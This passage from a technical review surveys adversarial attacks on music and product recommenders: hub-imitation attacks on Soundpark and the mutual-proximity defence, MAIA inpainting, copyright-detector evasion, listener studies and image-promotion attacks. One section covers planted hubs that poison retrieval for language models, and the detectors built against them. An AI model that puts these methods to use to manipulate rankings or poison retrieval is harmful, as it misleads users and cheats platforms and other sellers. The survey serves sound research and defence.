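### Three attacks on the corrected recommender

A defence that works against an unsuspecting attacker may fail against one who plans for it, so Hoedt and colleagues adapted the attack in three ways. Hoedt and colleagues list the settings with their published code. As before, ε is the hard limit on the change to any one audio sample, and a larger α favours closeness to the hub over quiet noise:

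| Recommender | What the attack optimises | ε | α | Songs turned into hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Small perturbation, small divergence | 0.1 | 25 | 44.1% |
| Corrected | Small perturbation, small divergence | 1.0 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Corrected | Small perturbation, high mutual proximity | 1.0 | 100 | 0.4% |
| Corrected | High mutual proximity only | 1.0 | none | 5.7% |

A limit of 1.0 allows a change as large as full volume, so the hard limit barely restricted the noise in the adapted attacks. Even so, the most successful of these attacks turned only about 285 of the 5,000 songs into hubs, compared with 2,206 before the correction.

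The successful songs also sounded worse. The mean signal-to-noise ratio was 39.0 dB on the original recommender, meaning the noise had about 1.1% of the music's amplitude. It fell to 28.3 dB (3.8%) for the attack that kept the old divergence term. For the attack that ignored the size of the perturbation, it fell to 20.4 dB (9.5%), which left the songs audibly damaged.

The 0.4% result is odd because an attacker who optimises the quantity that the recommender now uses should do at least as well as one who optimises the old divergence, but this attacker did worse. The search method may explain this. Mutual proximity is a count and, like the k-occurrence, has no useful gradient, so Hoedt and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no comparison in the count with a smooth curve, a hyperbolic tangent cut off at zero. But this curve is flat at zero for every song that fails the comparison, and almost flat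 near one for every song that passes it easily. If the altered song starts far from the hub, most comparisons fail and the gradient does little to guide the search. A better search might therefore beat 5.7%, which is the best of three attempts.

Hoedt and colleagues also tested whether the correction could reverse an attack that had already succeeded. They applied mutual proximity to the 2,206 songs that had become hubs on the original recommender, and all but 13 stopped being hubs. A platform could therefore undo this kind of damage without finding the altered files, as long as the attacker had not prepared for the correction.

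### Smaller gains

All these success rates depend on a k-occurrence threshold of 25, which stayed the same while the correction flattened the whole distribution. A k-occurrence above 25 put a song in the top 4% of the original catalogue, but only three songs (0.06%) exceeded 25 in the corrected one. The largest k-occurrence also fell from 393 to 35, and an attack that imitates a hub is unlikely to gain a song much more exposure than the hub has. With fewer and smaller hubs to imitate, success rates would have fallen even if songs were just as easy to move as before.

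A song that climbed from 0 lists to 12 would count as a failure in the table, even though it would have more than twice the average exposure of 5. In the corrected catalogue that Flexer and Stevens studied, few songs had a k-occurrence above 10 or 15, so 12 might be enough for a place near the top. Gains of this size are plausible, because on the original recommender the attack raised the k-occurrence of more than 90% of songs, including many that never became hubs. The same problem applies to the repair, because a song with a k-occurrence of 25 no longer counts as a hub but still gets five times the average exposure.

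The fixed threshold is fair for an attacker who only cares about the total number of lists, since twelve lists out of 5,000 is only 0.24% of the catalogue. The experiment gives good evidence that the correction stops a song from spreading across dozens or hundreds of lists. Setting the threshold at the top 4% of the corrected catalogue would be the natural way to test whether it also stops a song from doubling or tripling its exposure.

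### Aiming at one popular song

Hoedt and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that exploit hubs. A musician could instead make a song resemble one much-played song and hope to appear on its list. The formula does not prevent this, because it penalises one-sided closeness and this closeness is mutual. As the altered song x approaches its target t, d(x, t) shrinks towards zero, until almost every other song is farther from both x and t than they are from each other. Their mutual proximity then approaches its maximum.

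Even a single list could be valuable to an attacker, because three songs accounted for about a fifth of all plays in the Soundpark logs. A place beside one of them could bring more listeners than places beside 25 songs that hardly anyone opens. The attacker would not need a new method, since the original attack accepts any song as its target.

Later work on other retrieval systems suggests that this gap matters. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied search engines that return images or sounds for a typed query. Neural encoders turn the query and the files into vectors, and the engine returns the files whose vectors are closest to the query's. They criticised the Soundpark attack for assuming that the attacker already knows which items are hubs. Their own attack alters an image so that its vector moves towards the average of 100 sample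 queries, so it can work even in a collection with no hubs to copy. With a perturbation budget of 16, one altered image became the top result for an average of 85.1% of 25,000 test queries.

They then tested a defence called querybank normalisation. Like mutual proximity, it judges a similarity against what is usual for the item. The engine keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that rank at the top for those queries and resemble many of them. With this defence, the altered images never ranked first, although they stayed in the top ten for 12.2% of queries. It also slightly improved ordinary results, as mutual proximity did. By contrast, JPEG compression, blurring and other common image treatments lowered the rate of correct top results by an average of 14.1%.

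The defence did much less against images aimed at one subject. Zhang and colleagues sorted the queries into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built altered images for individual clusters. Such an image was the top result for all the queries in its cluster without the defence and for 95.3% of them with it. Images aimed at all queries containing a chosen word were the top result for 28.6% of those queries without the defence and 22.9% with it. The engine compares each item with a broad bank of queries, so an item that ranks highly for only a small group of queries does not look unusual. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the images to get past the defence.

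These figures come from a different correction and a different kind of system, so we can't use them to predict what would happen on Soundpark. The musical equivalent would be a song altered so that it is recommended to fans of one style. Mutual proximity compares the distance between two songs with their distances to the rest of the catalogue, and it might treat such a song as an ordinary member of its neighbourhood.

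### Cost, and screening uploads instead

The exact count needs the distance between every pair of songs, so the work grows with the square of the catalogue's size. A catalogue of 5,000 songs has about 12.5 million pairs, and one of a million songs has about 500 billion. Schnitzer and colleagues instead measure each song's distance to 30 randomly chosen songs and use the mean and spread to estimate how unusual a distance is for that song. They then multiply the estimates for the two songs in a pair.

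The shortcut was about as accurate as the full count in their tests, but it reduced hubness less. On 11,229 Soundpark songs, using a distance that combined timbre and rhythm, it increased the share of songs that appeared on at least one list from 72.6% to 86.2%. The largest hub still had a k-occurrence of 70, down from 242. An attacker would have better targets there than in the catalogue that Hoedt and colleagues attacked. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a faster variant of their defence let the altered images back into the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

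More recent work tries to detect artificial hubs rather than rescale every distance. It looks at systems that fetch documents or images for a language model, where one planted item could influence the answers to many questions. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) argue that corrections such as mutual proximity were built for natural hubs and are not enough on their own against an attacker who adapts. Their scanner found 90% of planted hubs while flagging only 0.2% of items. When it searched within single topics, it also found all the targeted hubs that a scan of the whole collection had missed.

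Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, screen each text before it enters the collection and hold back any that would rank highly for too many test queries. The screen caught every planted hub in their main test and stopped only about 1% of ordinary texts, but it also stopped 86% of the natural hubs. A similar screen using Soundpark's original distances would probably hold back many musicians whose songs are hubs by accident. Mutual proximity is gentler because it lowers a hub's exposure without treating the musician as an attacker.

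Screening also fails if the attacker spreads the attack over several uploads. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, placed ten texts around a single query. None of them was a hub, so nearly all passed the screen, and together they took the top ten places for that query. A classifier trained to distinguish such groups from genuine batches of texts on a narrow subject at the point of upload caught only 4.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that also used data on the demand for each query caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate.

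## Later attacks on music systems and what listeners hear

The Soundpark recommender described songs by their MFCCs, so the experiments did not show whether the attack works on newer systems, which use neural networks trained on large music collections. The researchers also did not test whether listeners could hear the changes. Later studies address both questions, but they test attacks on systems that identify recordings, find cover versions, or label genre and emotion. None measures how high a recommender ranks the altered song, so the evidence on rank in music still comes from Soundpark.

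### Moving the vector of a neural encoder

Li and colleagues compared six audio encoders inside recommenders, and CLAP-Music came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining) trains a network to give a recording and its written description similar vectors. Several CLAP models are public, so anyone can compute their gradients.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, attacked a CLAP encoder by altering 60 music tracks. They were studying how to trace a copied file back to its original, so an attack counted as successful if the system no longer matched the altered track to the unaltered one. The attack succeeded for all 60 tracks, even at a median signal-to-noise ratio of 43 dB, where the noise has 0.7% of the music's amplitude. This noise is quieter than the average Soundpark perturbation.

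A CLAP vector is therefore easy to push away from its starting point. A musician who wants exposure has to push it towards a particular place, such as a hub or a popular song, which can be much harder. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both for images. With OpenCLIP, an image encoder trained in a similar way to CLAP, changes of 2 grey levels out of 255 broke the match for every image. But even changes of 8 levels made an unrelated picture the top match for a chosen target in only 5% of cases. The requirement is less strict in a recommender, because a song only has to be among the nearest few and doesn't have to pass for a copy.

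In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) steered CLAP vectors towards chosen targets, but they used environmental sounds and did not test music-specific models.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, attacked networks that rate film music for qualities such as tension and tenderness. One network first estimated seven properties that a musician would recognise, including melodiousness and dissonance, and predicted the emotions from those. Under attack, its errors grew much less than those of networks that predicted emotions directly from sound, and it was about as robust as networks trained on altered examples. On unaltered music, its ratings correlated slightly less with those of experts (0.67, against 0.70 and 0.73). A recommender that compared songs by such properties might also be harder to manipulate, but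 nobody has tested this.

### MAIA: regenerating the passages that matter

An attacker can also replace parts of a song instead of adding noise to it. *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inpainting model, a generative network that fills gaps in a recording.

The attack first finds the parts of the song that most affect the model's answer. The white-box version does this with Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. A late layer of the network contains maps that each show where a learned pattern occurs in the spectrogram. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the answer's score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. High values mark the times and frequencies that support the answer.

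The black-box version has no gradients, so it silences one short stretch at a time, for example half a second, and queries the model:

importance = (error with the stretch silenced − error with the full song) / length of the stretch

It then splits the most important stretch into smaller pieces and measures again.

Next, the attack removes the important passages and fills the gaps with GACELA, a network that reconstructs missing music from what comes before and after. The white-box version adjusts the new passage with gradient steps meant to keep it close to the original and make the attacked model fail. It does this for up to ten rounds, running the passage through GACELA again after each step so that it still fits its surroundings. The black-box version searches over the codes from which GACELA generates audio. It queries the model with a batch of candidates, then draws the next batch from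 codes near the most successful ones, using up to 1,000 queries in total.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested MAIA on a genre classifier and on CoverHunter, which finds other versions of a given song. They measured CoverHunter by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct versions come first in its results. A hundred listeners rated how noticeable the changes were, from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference).

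| Attack | Genre accuracy | Listener score | Cover song precision | Listener score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | | 0.845 | |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | 0.512 | 3.3 | 0.560 | 3.4 |
| MAIA (white-box) | 0.466 | 3.8 | 0.488 | 4.0 |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries (black-box) | 0.654 | 3.0 | 0.639 | 3.0 |
| MAIA (black-box) | 0.601 | 3.3 | 0.594 | 3.6 |

MAIA did more damage than the older methods and sounded better. Results on two automatic measures of audio quality, where lower is better, were consistent with the listeners' judgments. The log-spectral distance is the average difference between the spectra of the original and the altered song. For cover songs, it was 1.58 with white-box MAIA and 1.94 with the Carlini and Wagner method. The Fréchet audio distance, which compares features that a music network extracts from the two sets of tracks, was 11.25 with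 white-box MAIA and 12.11 with the Carlini and Wagner method.

The paper also reports success rates, which are hard to reconcile with these results. White-box MAIA succeeded on 93.5% of genre clips and 92.8% of cover song clips, and the black-box version on 77.9% and 80.1%. The paper counts an attack as successful when the model gets the test clip wrong, so a 93.5% success rate should leave genre accuracy at 6.5% at most, but the reported accuracy is 46.6%. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is safer to conclude that the attack cut accuracy by a little under half.

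The listener scores also fall short of "imperceptible", since an average of 4.0 means that at least some listeners heard a difference. The paper does not give a score for an unaltered clip, which would show how far ratings fall below 5 when there is no change to hear.

Cover song identification systems return a ranked list, as recommender systems do, but MAIA pushes correct results down the list, whereas a musician wants to move a song up. An attacker could try replacing the error term with the distance to a hub, as in the Soundpark attack. MAIA's black-box version would be harder to adapt, because it needs the model's feedback on each of up to 1,000 altered versions, and a streaming service is unlikely to provide that feedback.

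### Auditory masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, so a strong tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a faint one at 1,100 hertz but does little to hide one at 5,000. The effect also outlasts the loud sound by a fraction of a second, so a drum hit can cover faint noise just after it. MP3 encoders use models of masking to select which details to discard. An attacker can use similar models to calculate how much noise the music will cover at each moment and frequency, and keep the perturbation below that limit. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) describes an attack on detectors of AI-generated singing that confines its noise to frequency bands where the recording is loud.

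Using masking to hide the noise would probably make the Soundpark attack less efficient. Faint noise shifts MFCCs most in frequency bands where the song is almost silent, and the music can't mask it there. Noise hidden in the loud bands would have to be stronger to shift the MFCCs as much.

### Copyright detection and a model of listeners' ratings

The work on copyright detection, where the attacker wants a platform to miss a protected song, includes a more detailed listener study. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) started from the published method behind the song-recognition app Shazam, which identifies a recording by the positions of the peaks in its spectrogram. They rewrote a simple version of the method as a small neural network so that they could use its gradients to alter songs and move the peaks. Without access to the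 inner workings of YouTube's Content ID or the recognition service AudioTag, they got excerpts from two pop songs past both systems once the perturbation was large enough.

In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) wanted to get altered music past YouTube with changes that bother listeners less, so they began by modelling what listeners notice. They made 60 pairs of five-second clips from eight genres, each pairing an original with a version that had added noise or extra notes. Thirty-five students aged 20 to 35 rated the difference on a scale from 0 to 5. A rating below 1 meant that they heard no noise, 1 to 2 that they noticed it only after listening many times, 2 to 3 that it was slight but noticeable, and above 3 that the clip was noisy. They all used the same earphones and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

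For each pair, Duan and colleagues calculated how much the pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness had changed. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the average rating from these four numbers. They call the prediction qDev, for quantified deviation.

The spectrogram peaks that copyright detectors look for come mostly from the overtones of notes, which also give an instrument its timbre. Duan and colleagues therefore chose to change the timbre, and left the pitch and rhythm almost alone so that listeners would notice less. Their attack plays the song's own notes on other instruments and mixes them quietly into the recording. With s for the original and δₖ for the notes played on instrument k, it looks for the volumes θₖ that

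minimise qDev(s, s + θ₁δ₁ + … + θ₇δ₇), provided that the detector no longer recognises the song

qDev has no usable gradient, so the attack tries out combinations of volumes in small steps. It also cuts the recording into six parts where the timbre changes most and chooses the volumes for each part separately. During the search, it checks each mix against a home-made detector, which Duan and colleagues had calibrated on YouTube's responses to sample clips.

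They then collected ratings for clips altered just enough to pass YouTube's real detector, from 14 of the original listeners and 15 new ones. For classical music, the original listeners gave the added instruments an average rating of 0.71, and the new listeners gave them 1.61. The 2019 method scored 3.15 and 2.91, and a variant that used masking to hide its noise scored 2.59 and 2.56. Rock was harder to alter unobtrusively, and the added instruments scored 2.04 and 2.60.

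A larger test compared the methods on 240 clips each, uploaded to a private YouTube channel. Getting 80% of clips past the detector required a predicted rating of 2.53 with the added instruments, 3.60 with the masked noise, and nearly 4 with the 2019 method. The model that predicted these ratings was less accurate on new clips, where its typical error rose from about 0.4 points in the original study to 0.6 for returning listeners and 0.8 for new ones. These errors are still smaller than the gap between the added instruments and the other two methods.

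In these tests, listeners could compare each altered clip with the original. Duan and colleagues also played 16 longer clips without the originals and asked people who did not know the song whether anything sounded abnormal. They report that about 81% of the first group and 70% of the second did not clearly notice a problem. Nobody called the R&B clips abnormal, but at least 30% of the answers for rock were "yes". The paper mentions no unaltered clips in this test, so we can't tell how often people would have called an unaltered rock song abnormal.

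The test without the original is more relevant to promotion, because when a musician uploads a new song, nobody else has the unaltered version to compare it with. A quiet extra cello may be audible and still pass as part of the arrangement. This makes the attacker's job easier than if the change had to be imperceptible, and it also makes manipulating a recommender harder to distinguish from producing a record. However, the participants were all students without musical expertise, and a sound engineer might be harder to fool.

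Duan and colleagues reported the weakness to Google, which first classified it as an abuse risk and then decided not to track it as a security bug. Google said that it takes down copyrighted content when the owner asks.

Some fingerprints are much easier to evade. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that changing the pitch by a quarter of a semitone, the smallest step they tried, typically broke a match in the open-source tool Chromaprint. Chromaprint still recognised all 60 tracks after their gradient attack on CLAP. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made fingerprints more robust to edits such as pitch changes, time stretching and compression by building them on pretrained music networks. An attacker could use those networks' gradients, and training on ordinary edits does not necessarily protect against optimised ones.

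### How well the signal-to-noise ratio predicts what people hear

Most studies of attacks on music report the signal-to-noise ratio as evidence that listeners will not notice the change. Duan and colleagues checked this against listeners' ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for the signal-to-noise ratio, 0.09 for the largest change to any one sample, and 0.39 for the overall size of the perturbation. It was 0.96 for qDev, but the researchers had fitted qDev to ratings from the same study, which inflates the figure.

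*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed MAIA, reports a much larger study with 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music. The team altered ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks in six ways: two types of broadband noise, noise in a single frequency band, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the volume range. At least five people rated each of the resulting 18,000 pairs. In a second test, listeners heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings and 0.26 with the choices. The best existing measure, a Fréchet audio distance based on the music network MERT, reached 0.35 and 0.44.

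Their own model, PAMT, places a small trainable network on top of MERT. The network is trained to give a clip and its altered copy similar vectors, and different clips dissimilar ones. Its correlation with the listeners' choices was 0.65 on held-out clips. During training, the network also takes the type and strength of each alteration as input. The paper does not say what input to use when these are unknown, as they would be for a suspicious upload.

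PAMT also helped defend against attacks. Liu, Sang and colleagues used it to generate altered examples that should sound close to the originals, and trained a cover song system and a genre classifier on them, but did not test a recommender. Under the worst of several attacks, cover song precision was 0.535 with this training, 0.315 with standard adversarial training and 0.021 with no defence. The corresponding genre accuracies were 0.465, 0.330 and 0.035.

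The low correlations for the signal-to-noise ratio partly reflect the mix of alterations in both studies. If a song plays 1% slower, its samples soon stop lining up with the original and the ratio becomes very poor, although few people would notice the change. The ratio is therefore a bad way to compare a speed change with a hiss, but it may do better at comparing a hiss with a fainter hiss, which is closer to how the Soundpark researchers used it. Liu, Sang and colleagues tested simulated alterations rather than the output of real attacks, so their figures may not apply to optimised noise.

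Even for a single type of noise, the ratio does not show at what level people start to hear it. Prinz and colleagues described the noise in their Soundpark songs as often inaudible at around 40 dB. Flexer and Widmer, who worked on that study, call its samples at around 40 dB "moderately perceptible" in their 2025 paper with Hoedt. A formal listening test could settle the question.

*Dompteur* (2021), a study of attacks on speech recognition, used a standard listening test called MUSHRA and included music among the samples. Listeners rate several versions of a clip side by side, including an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately noisy version. Their ratings of the copy show how often they report differences that don't exist. Running the same test on a sample of the Soundpark songs that became hubs would show how many of them listeners can tell from the originals.

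## Product images that promote new items

Few studies of altered music have measured the effect on recommendation lists. Several studies of product photos have done so since 2020, when two groups tried different ways to raise a product's rank. In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) altered photos until an image classifier labelled them as a more popular kind of product. Liu and Larson targeted the ranking directly. They posted the first version of their paper a few weeks before the workshop that had *TAaMR* on its programme.

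### Moving a photo into a popular class

TAaMR stands for Targeted Adversarial Attack against Multimedia Recommender Systems. VBPR and similar recommenders take their image features from one of the last layers of a network trained to classify photos. If that network misclassifies socks as running shoes, the features of the socks should resemble those of running shoes, and the recommender may rank the socks higher if running shoes are popular.

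The code that Di Noia and colleagues published shows the order of the experiment. They classified every photo, stored its features and generated recommendations from the clean images. They used the resulting lists to see which classes the recommender favoured, and chose a source class (such as socks) and a target class (such as running shoes) on that basis. They then perturbed the photos of the source class, extracted the features again, generated new recommendations and compared the lists. A final script measured how much the photos had visibly changed.

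The perturbation follows the one-step recipe for raising a score, with the probability of the target class in place of the score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln P(target class | x))

Di Noia and colleagues also used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. They attacked VBPR and AMR, a variant of VBPR with adversarial training, on two fashion data sets. They report that the attack changed the recommendation lists without changing how people would judge the photos.

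Their measure of success was the category hit ratio, the share of places in a user's top K that go to products of the attacked class. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) later defined it formally. The ratio suits an attacker who wants to promote a whole category, but it doesn't measure how much a single seller gains. If an attack on 500 kinds of socks raises their category hit ratio to 5% in lists of 20, each list contains one pair of socks on average, and each kind appears on an average of one list in 500.

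The attackers in these studies are also powerful. Anelli and colleagues assume someone who has seen all the recommendation lists, knows the image network completely and can replace photos on the shop's own servers. *Towards Robust Recommenders* (2020) called the assumptions behind these early image attacks impractical.

### A new class without a new rank

The classifier and the recommender use the same feature vector f differently. The classifier's last layer gives each class c a score w_c · f + b_c and picks the class with the highest score. VBPR calculates how much user u likes the product's appearance as (Eᵀθᵤ) · f. TAaMR changes f until the target class has the highest class score, a condition that includes neither E nor θᵤ.

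A hypothetical network might have only three features: a score for socks, a score for running shoes, and a certain user's preference score. A photo of socks has the features (4, 1, 2). A perturbation that changes them to (2, 3, 2) makes the classifier label the photo as running shoes but leaves the user's score at 2. Changing them to (2, 3, 1) instead produces the same label but lowers the user's score to 1. In a real network the features are entangled, so the user's score will usually change, and it can rise or fall.

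Classes are also much coarser than a shop's catalogue. In the standard classifiers, the single class "jersey, T-shirt, tee shirt" covers every T-shirt on sale, and the recommender still has to rank them. A class may collect many clicks simply because it contains many products, most of which rank low.

The method helps least when the product already belongs to the popular class. In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a shoe whose target class is also "shoe". The attack can then only raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already assigns, which doesn't help a seller compete with other shoe sellers.

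### The two-stage test

Liu and Larson therefore dropped the classifier's label and optimised features or scores that the ranker uses. They tested this on Amazon Men, which has 34,244 users, 110,636 products and 254,870 interactions, and Tradesy, which has 33,864 users, 326,393 products and 655,409 interactions. Products in both data sets average only about two interactions each.

Liu and Larson used a two-stage recommender in which a matrix factorisation model first picked 1,000 candidates for each user. They ignored the order of these candidates, so that the visual ranker alone determined the final ranking. The visual ranker was AlexRank, VBPR or DVBPR. It ranked each list of 1,002 products twice, once with the cold product's original photo and once with the altered one. Liu and Larson also tracked the ordinary test product, which the user had interacted with. They repeated this for every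 user with each of the 1,000 cold products, so each hit rate on Amazon Men is an average over about 34 million lists.

This set-up makes the attack harder because the new product competes with products that the first stage has already selected as good matches for the user. But it also makes the attack easier, since the platform passes the new product to the ranker for every user. A real shop might try out a new listing on a small share of its visitors, and the hit rates would then apply only to those visitors.

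### The insider attack

Liu and Larson defined three attackers by what they know. The insider works at the platform and has the trained model, including the vectors that describe users' tastes. With X for the original photo, δ for the perturbation and Φ for the image network, the insider looks for the δ within the budget that makes the following sum, taken over all users u, as large as possible:

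| Ranker | Sum to maximise |
|---|---|
| AlexRank | Σᵤ −(average of ‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(Xⱼ)‖² over the products j in u's history) |
| VBPR | Σᵤ θᵤ · E Φ(X + δ) |
| DVBPR | Σᵤ exp(θᵤ · Φ(X + δ)) |

For VBPR, the sum equals the number of users times the score for one imaginary user whose taste vector is the average of all the real users' vectors. An insider would therefore need to take only that average vector and the image part of the model.

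The AlexRank sum also simplifies, because the average squared distance from a point to a user's products equals the squared distance to the mean of those products, plus a constant that depends on how spread out they are. The sum over users is therefore smallest when the photo's features lie at the mean of all the users' means. The same geometry produced hubs at Soundpark, where songs near the centre of the data were close to almost everything. A real photo's features rarely lie at the centre, but a perturbation can move them there.

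DVBPR's exponential function weights users unequally. Raising a score from 5 to 6 adds about 255 to the sum, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds less than 5. The attack therefore favours users who already like the product well and may need only a small increase in score for it to enter their top five.

In each case, the search alternates gradient steps with clipping, then rounds the pixel values to whole numbers so the result can be saved as a normal image file. Processing 1,000 photos took about two hours on a single graphics card, or about seven seconds each.

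### The expert attack

The expert has no user vectors but does have the image network, and can name a product that sells well to serve as the hook item. The perturbation then has to make

‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_hook)‖

as small as possible. Liu and Larson used the product with the most interactions in each data set, which was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy. They looked these up in the training data, but a merchant could guess a good hook from advertising or sales trends. The hook does not have to be among a user's candidates, because it serves only to mark a promising region of the feature space.

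An attacker could realistically know this much if the shop uses a public network. With DVBPR, the attacker has to obtain the shop's private network, which requires something close to insider access.

### Results at full strength

With a perturbation budget of 32, the HR@5 of the new products changed as follows. Chance is 0.0050.

| Photo | AlexRank, Amazon | VBPR, Amazon | DVBPR, Amazon | AlexRank, Tradesy | VBPR, Tradesy | DVBPR, Tradesy |
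|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| Insider attack | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
| Expert attack | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |

On Amazon with DVBPR, the insider moved an average new product from the top five of about 34 users to the top five of nearly 24,700, or 144 times the chance level. With VBPR, the product reached about 54 times chance. The attack was probably less effective on VBPR because its behavioural terms favour products with a history of user interactions.

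The expert attack's results were much more mixed. Against DVBPR on Amazon, it raised the hit rate to 13 times chance. The promoted products made the top five over three times as often as the ordinary test products (0.0646 against 0.0195), even though each test product was one the user had chosen. Against VBPR on Amazon, the attack raised the hit rate almost ninefold, to three times chance, but the ordinary test products still did better, at 0.0191. In the three combinations that involve AlexRank or Tradesy's VBPR, the new products stayed below chance.

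Part of the problem is the hook, a grey coat that Liu and Larson note had a rather low hit rate on Tradesy, so an imitation had little to gain. An item can be popular with shoppers without ranking high in a visual ranker. AlexRank doesn't use popularity, and VBPR stores much of a bestseller's success in behavioural terms, which copying the photo can't reproduce. A Soundpark hub was a better item to imitate because its exposure came entirely from features the attacker could reproduce.

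Liu and Larson also measured the change in the average score, and one result is puzzling. On Tradesy, the insider attack on VBPR lowered the new products' average score by 0.79, although the attack is meant to raise it. The hit rate still rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783. They correctly note that a lower average score does not rule out a better rank, since scores can rise for a few users while falling for many. But this does not explain why the search ended with a lower average score than it started with. The sign may be a misprint.

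Other sellers lost some exposure. On Amazon, the insider attack lowered the hit rate of the ordinary test products by a quarter with AlexRank, by 13% with DVBPR and hardly at all with VBPR. The expert attack barely lowered it with any of the three. All these results come from altering one product at a time, and Liu and Larson call for tests with several.

They also varied the length of the vectors in which VBPR and DVBPR store tastes and styles, from 10 or 20 numbers up to 100. Shorter vectors tended to make the attacks more effective. This may be because a model with few numbers per user has to represent different people similarly, so one photo can score highly for more of them. A company that shortens its vectors to save storage may make its recommender easier to manipulate.

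### Smaller perturbations

A budget of 32 lets every colour value change by up to an eighth of the full range, twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues kept to in their later experiments. Liu and Larson repeated the attacks with smaller budgets on 100 of the new products. These are the hit rates on Amazon Men:

| Ranker and attack | Original | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
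| AlexRank, insider | 0.0023 | 0.7856 | 0.8180 | 0.8258 | 0.8297 |
| AlexRank, expert | 0.0023 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| VBPR, insider | 0.0018 | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
| VBPR, expert | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR, insider | 0.0007 | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| DVBPR, expert | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

When an insider attacks AlexRank or VBPR, a faint perturbation is nearly as effective as a strong one. Against DVBPR, the insider only just reaches the chance level at ε = 4, and the attack becomes powerful only when ε is 16 or more. Liu and Larson do not explain the difference.

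They conclude that large perturbations are unnecessary in most cases. The results support this only for the insider attack. At ε = 4, the expert attack stayed below chance in all six combinations of ranker and shop, and with VBPR on the Amazon data it did worse than the unaltered photo.

With AlexRank, the expert's hit rate is the same at every budget. Apparently, even the smallest perturbation brings the photo roughly close enough to the jeans, and the jeans' own position then limits the hit rate. With VBPR and DVBPR, the expert passes the chance level on Amazon at ε = 8. However, the sample of 100 products is small. At ε = 32, the insider's hit rate on VBPR was 0.36 in this sample and 0.27 for all 1,000 products.

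### Showing the hook openly

In the semantic attack, the merchant puts the hook item into the new product's picture, which requires no network, gradient or inside knowledge. Liu and Larson shrank the photo of the jeans, pasted it beside the new product and added a caption such as "match your jeans". The change is perceptible, but a shopper has no reason to find it suspicious. A more careful merchant could photograph a model wearing both items. Liu and Larson made an example of this kind but did not test the method on all 1,000 products because of the work involved.

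On Amazon, the pasted jeans raised HR@5 with DVBPR to 0.0181, which is 3.6 times chance. At that rate, an average new product is shown to about 620 users instead of 34. The other results were weak. On Amazon, HR@5 was 0.0017 with AlexRank and 0.0027 with VBPR. On Tradesy, the pasted coat doubled HR@5 to 0.0048 with VBPR but lowered it with AlexRank and DVBPR.

Liu and Larson did not try pasting in an unpopular product, so it is unclear how much the jeans' popularity mattered. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control for short videos in *Beyond Covers and Titles*. They searched for captions, stickers and hashtags that would promote a new video to an unrelated audience. The best edits raised the video by 32.0 percentile points in the ranking, and the same search with random words raised it by 25.7. Most of the gain therefore came from finding any visible edit that the model scored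 too highly.

### TAaMR on new products

Liu and Larson also ran TAaMR in their own test, with T-shirts as the target class on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. The table shows the change in HR@5 compared with the original photos:

| Attack | AlexRank, Amazon | VBPR, Amazon | DVBPR, Amazon | AlexRank, Tradesy | VBPR, Tradesy | DVBPR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAaMR, one step | −0.0010 | +0.0014 | +0.0070 | −0.0002 | +0.0183 | −0.0008 |
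| TAaMR, 20 steps | +0.0100 | −0.0011 | −0.0005 | +0.0019 | −0.0014 | −0.0004 |
| Expert attack | +0.0025 | +0.0133 | +0.0636 | −0.0001 | +0.0026 | +0.0373 |

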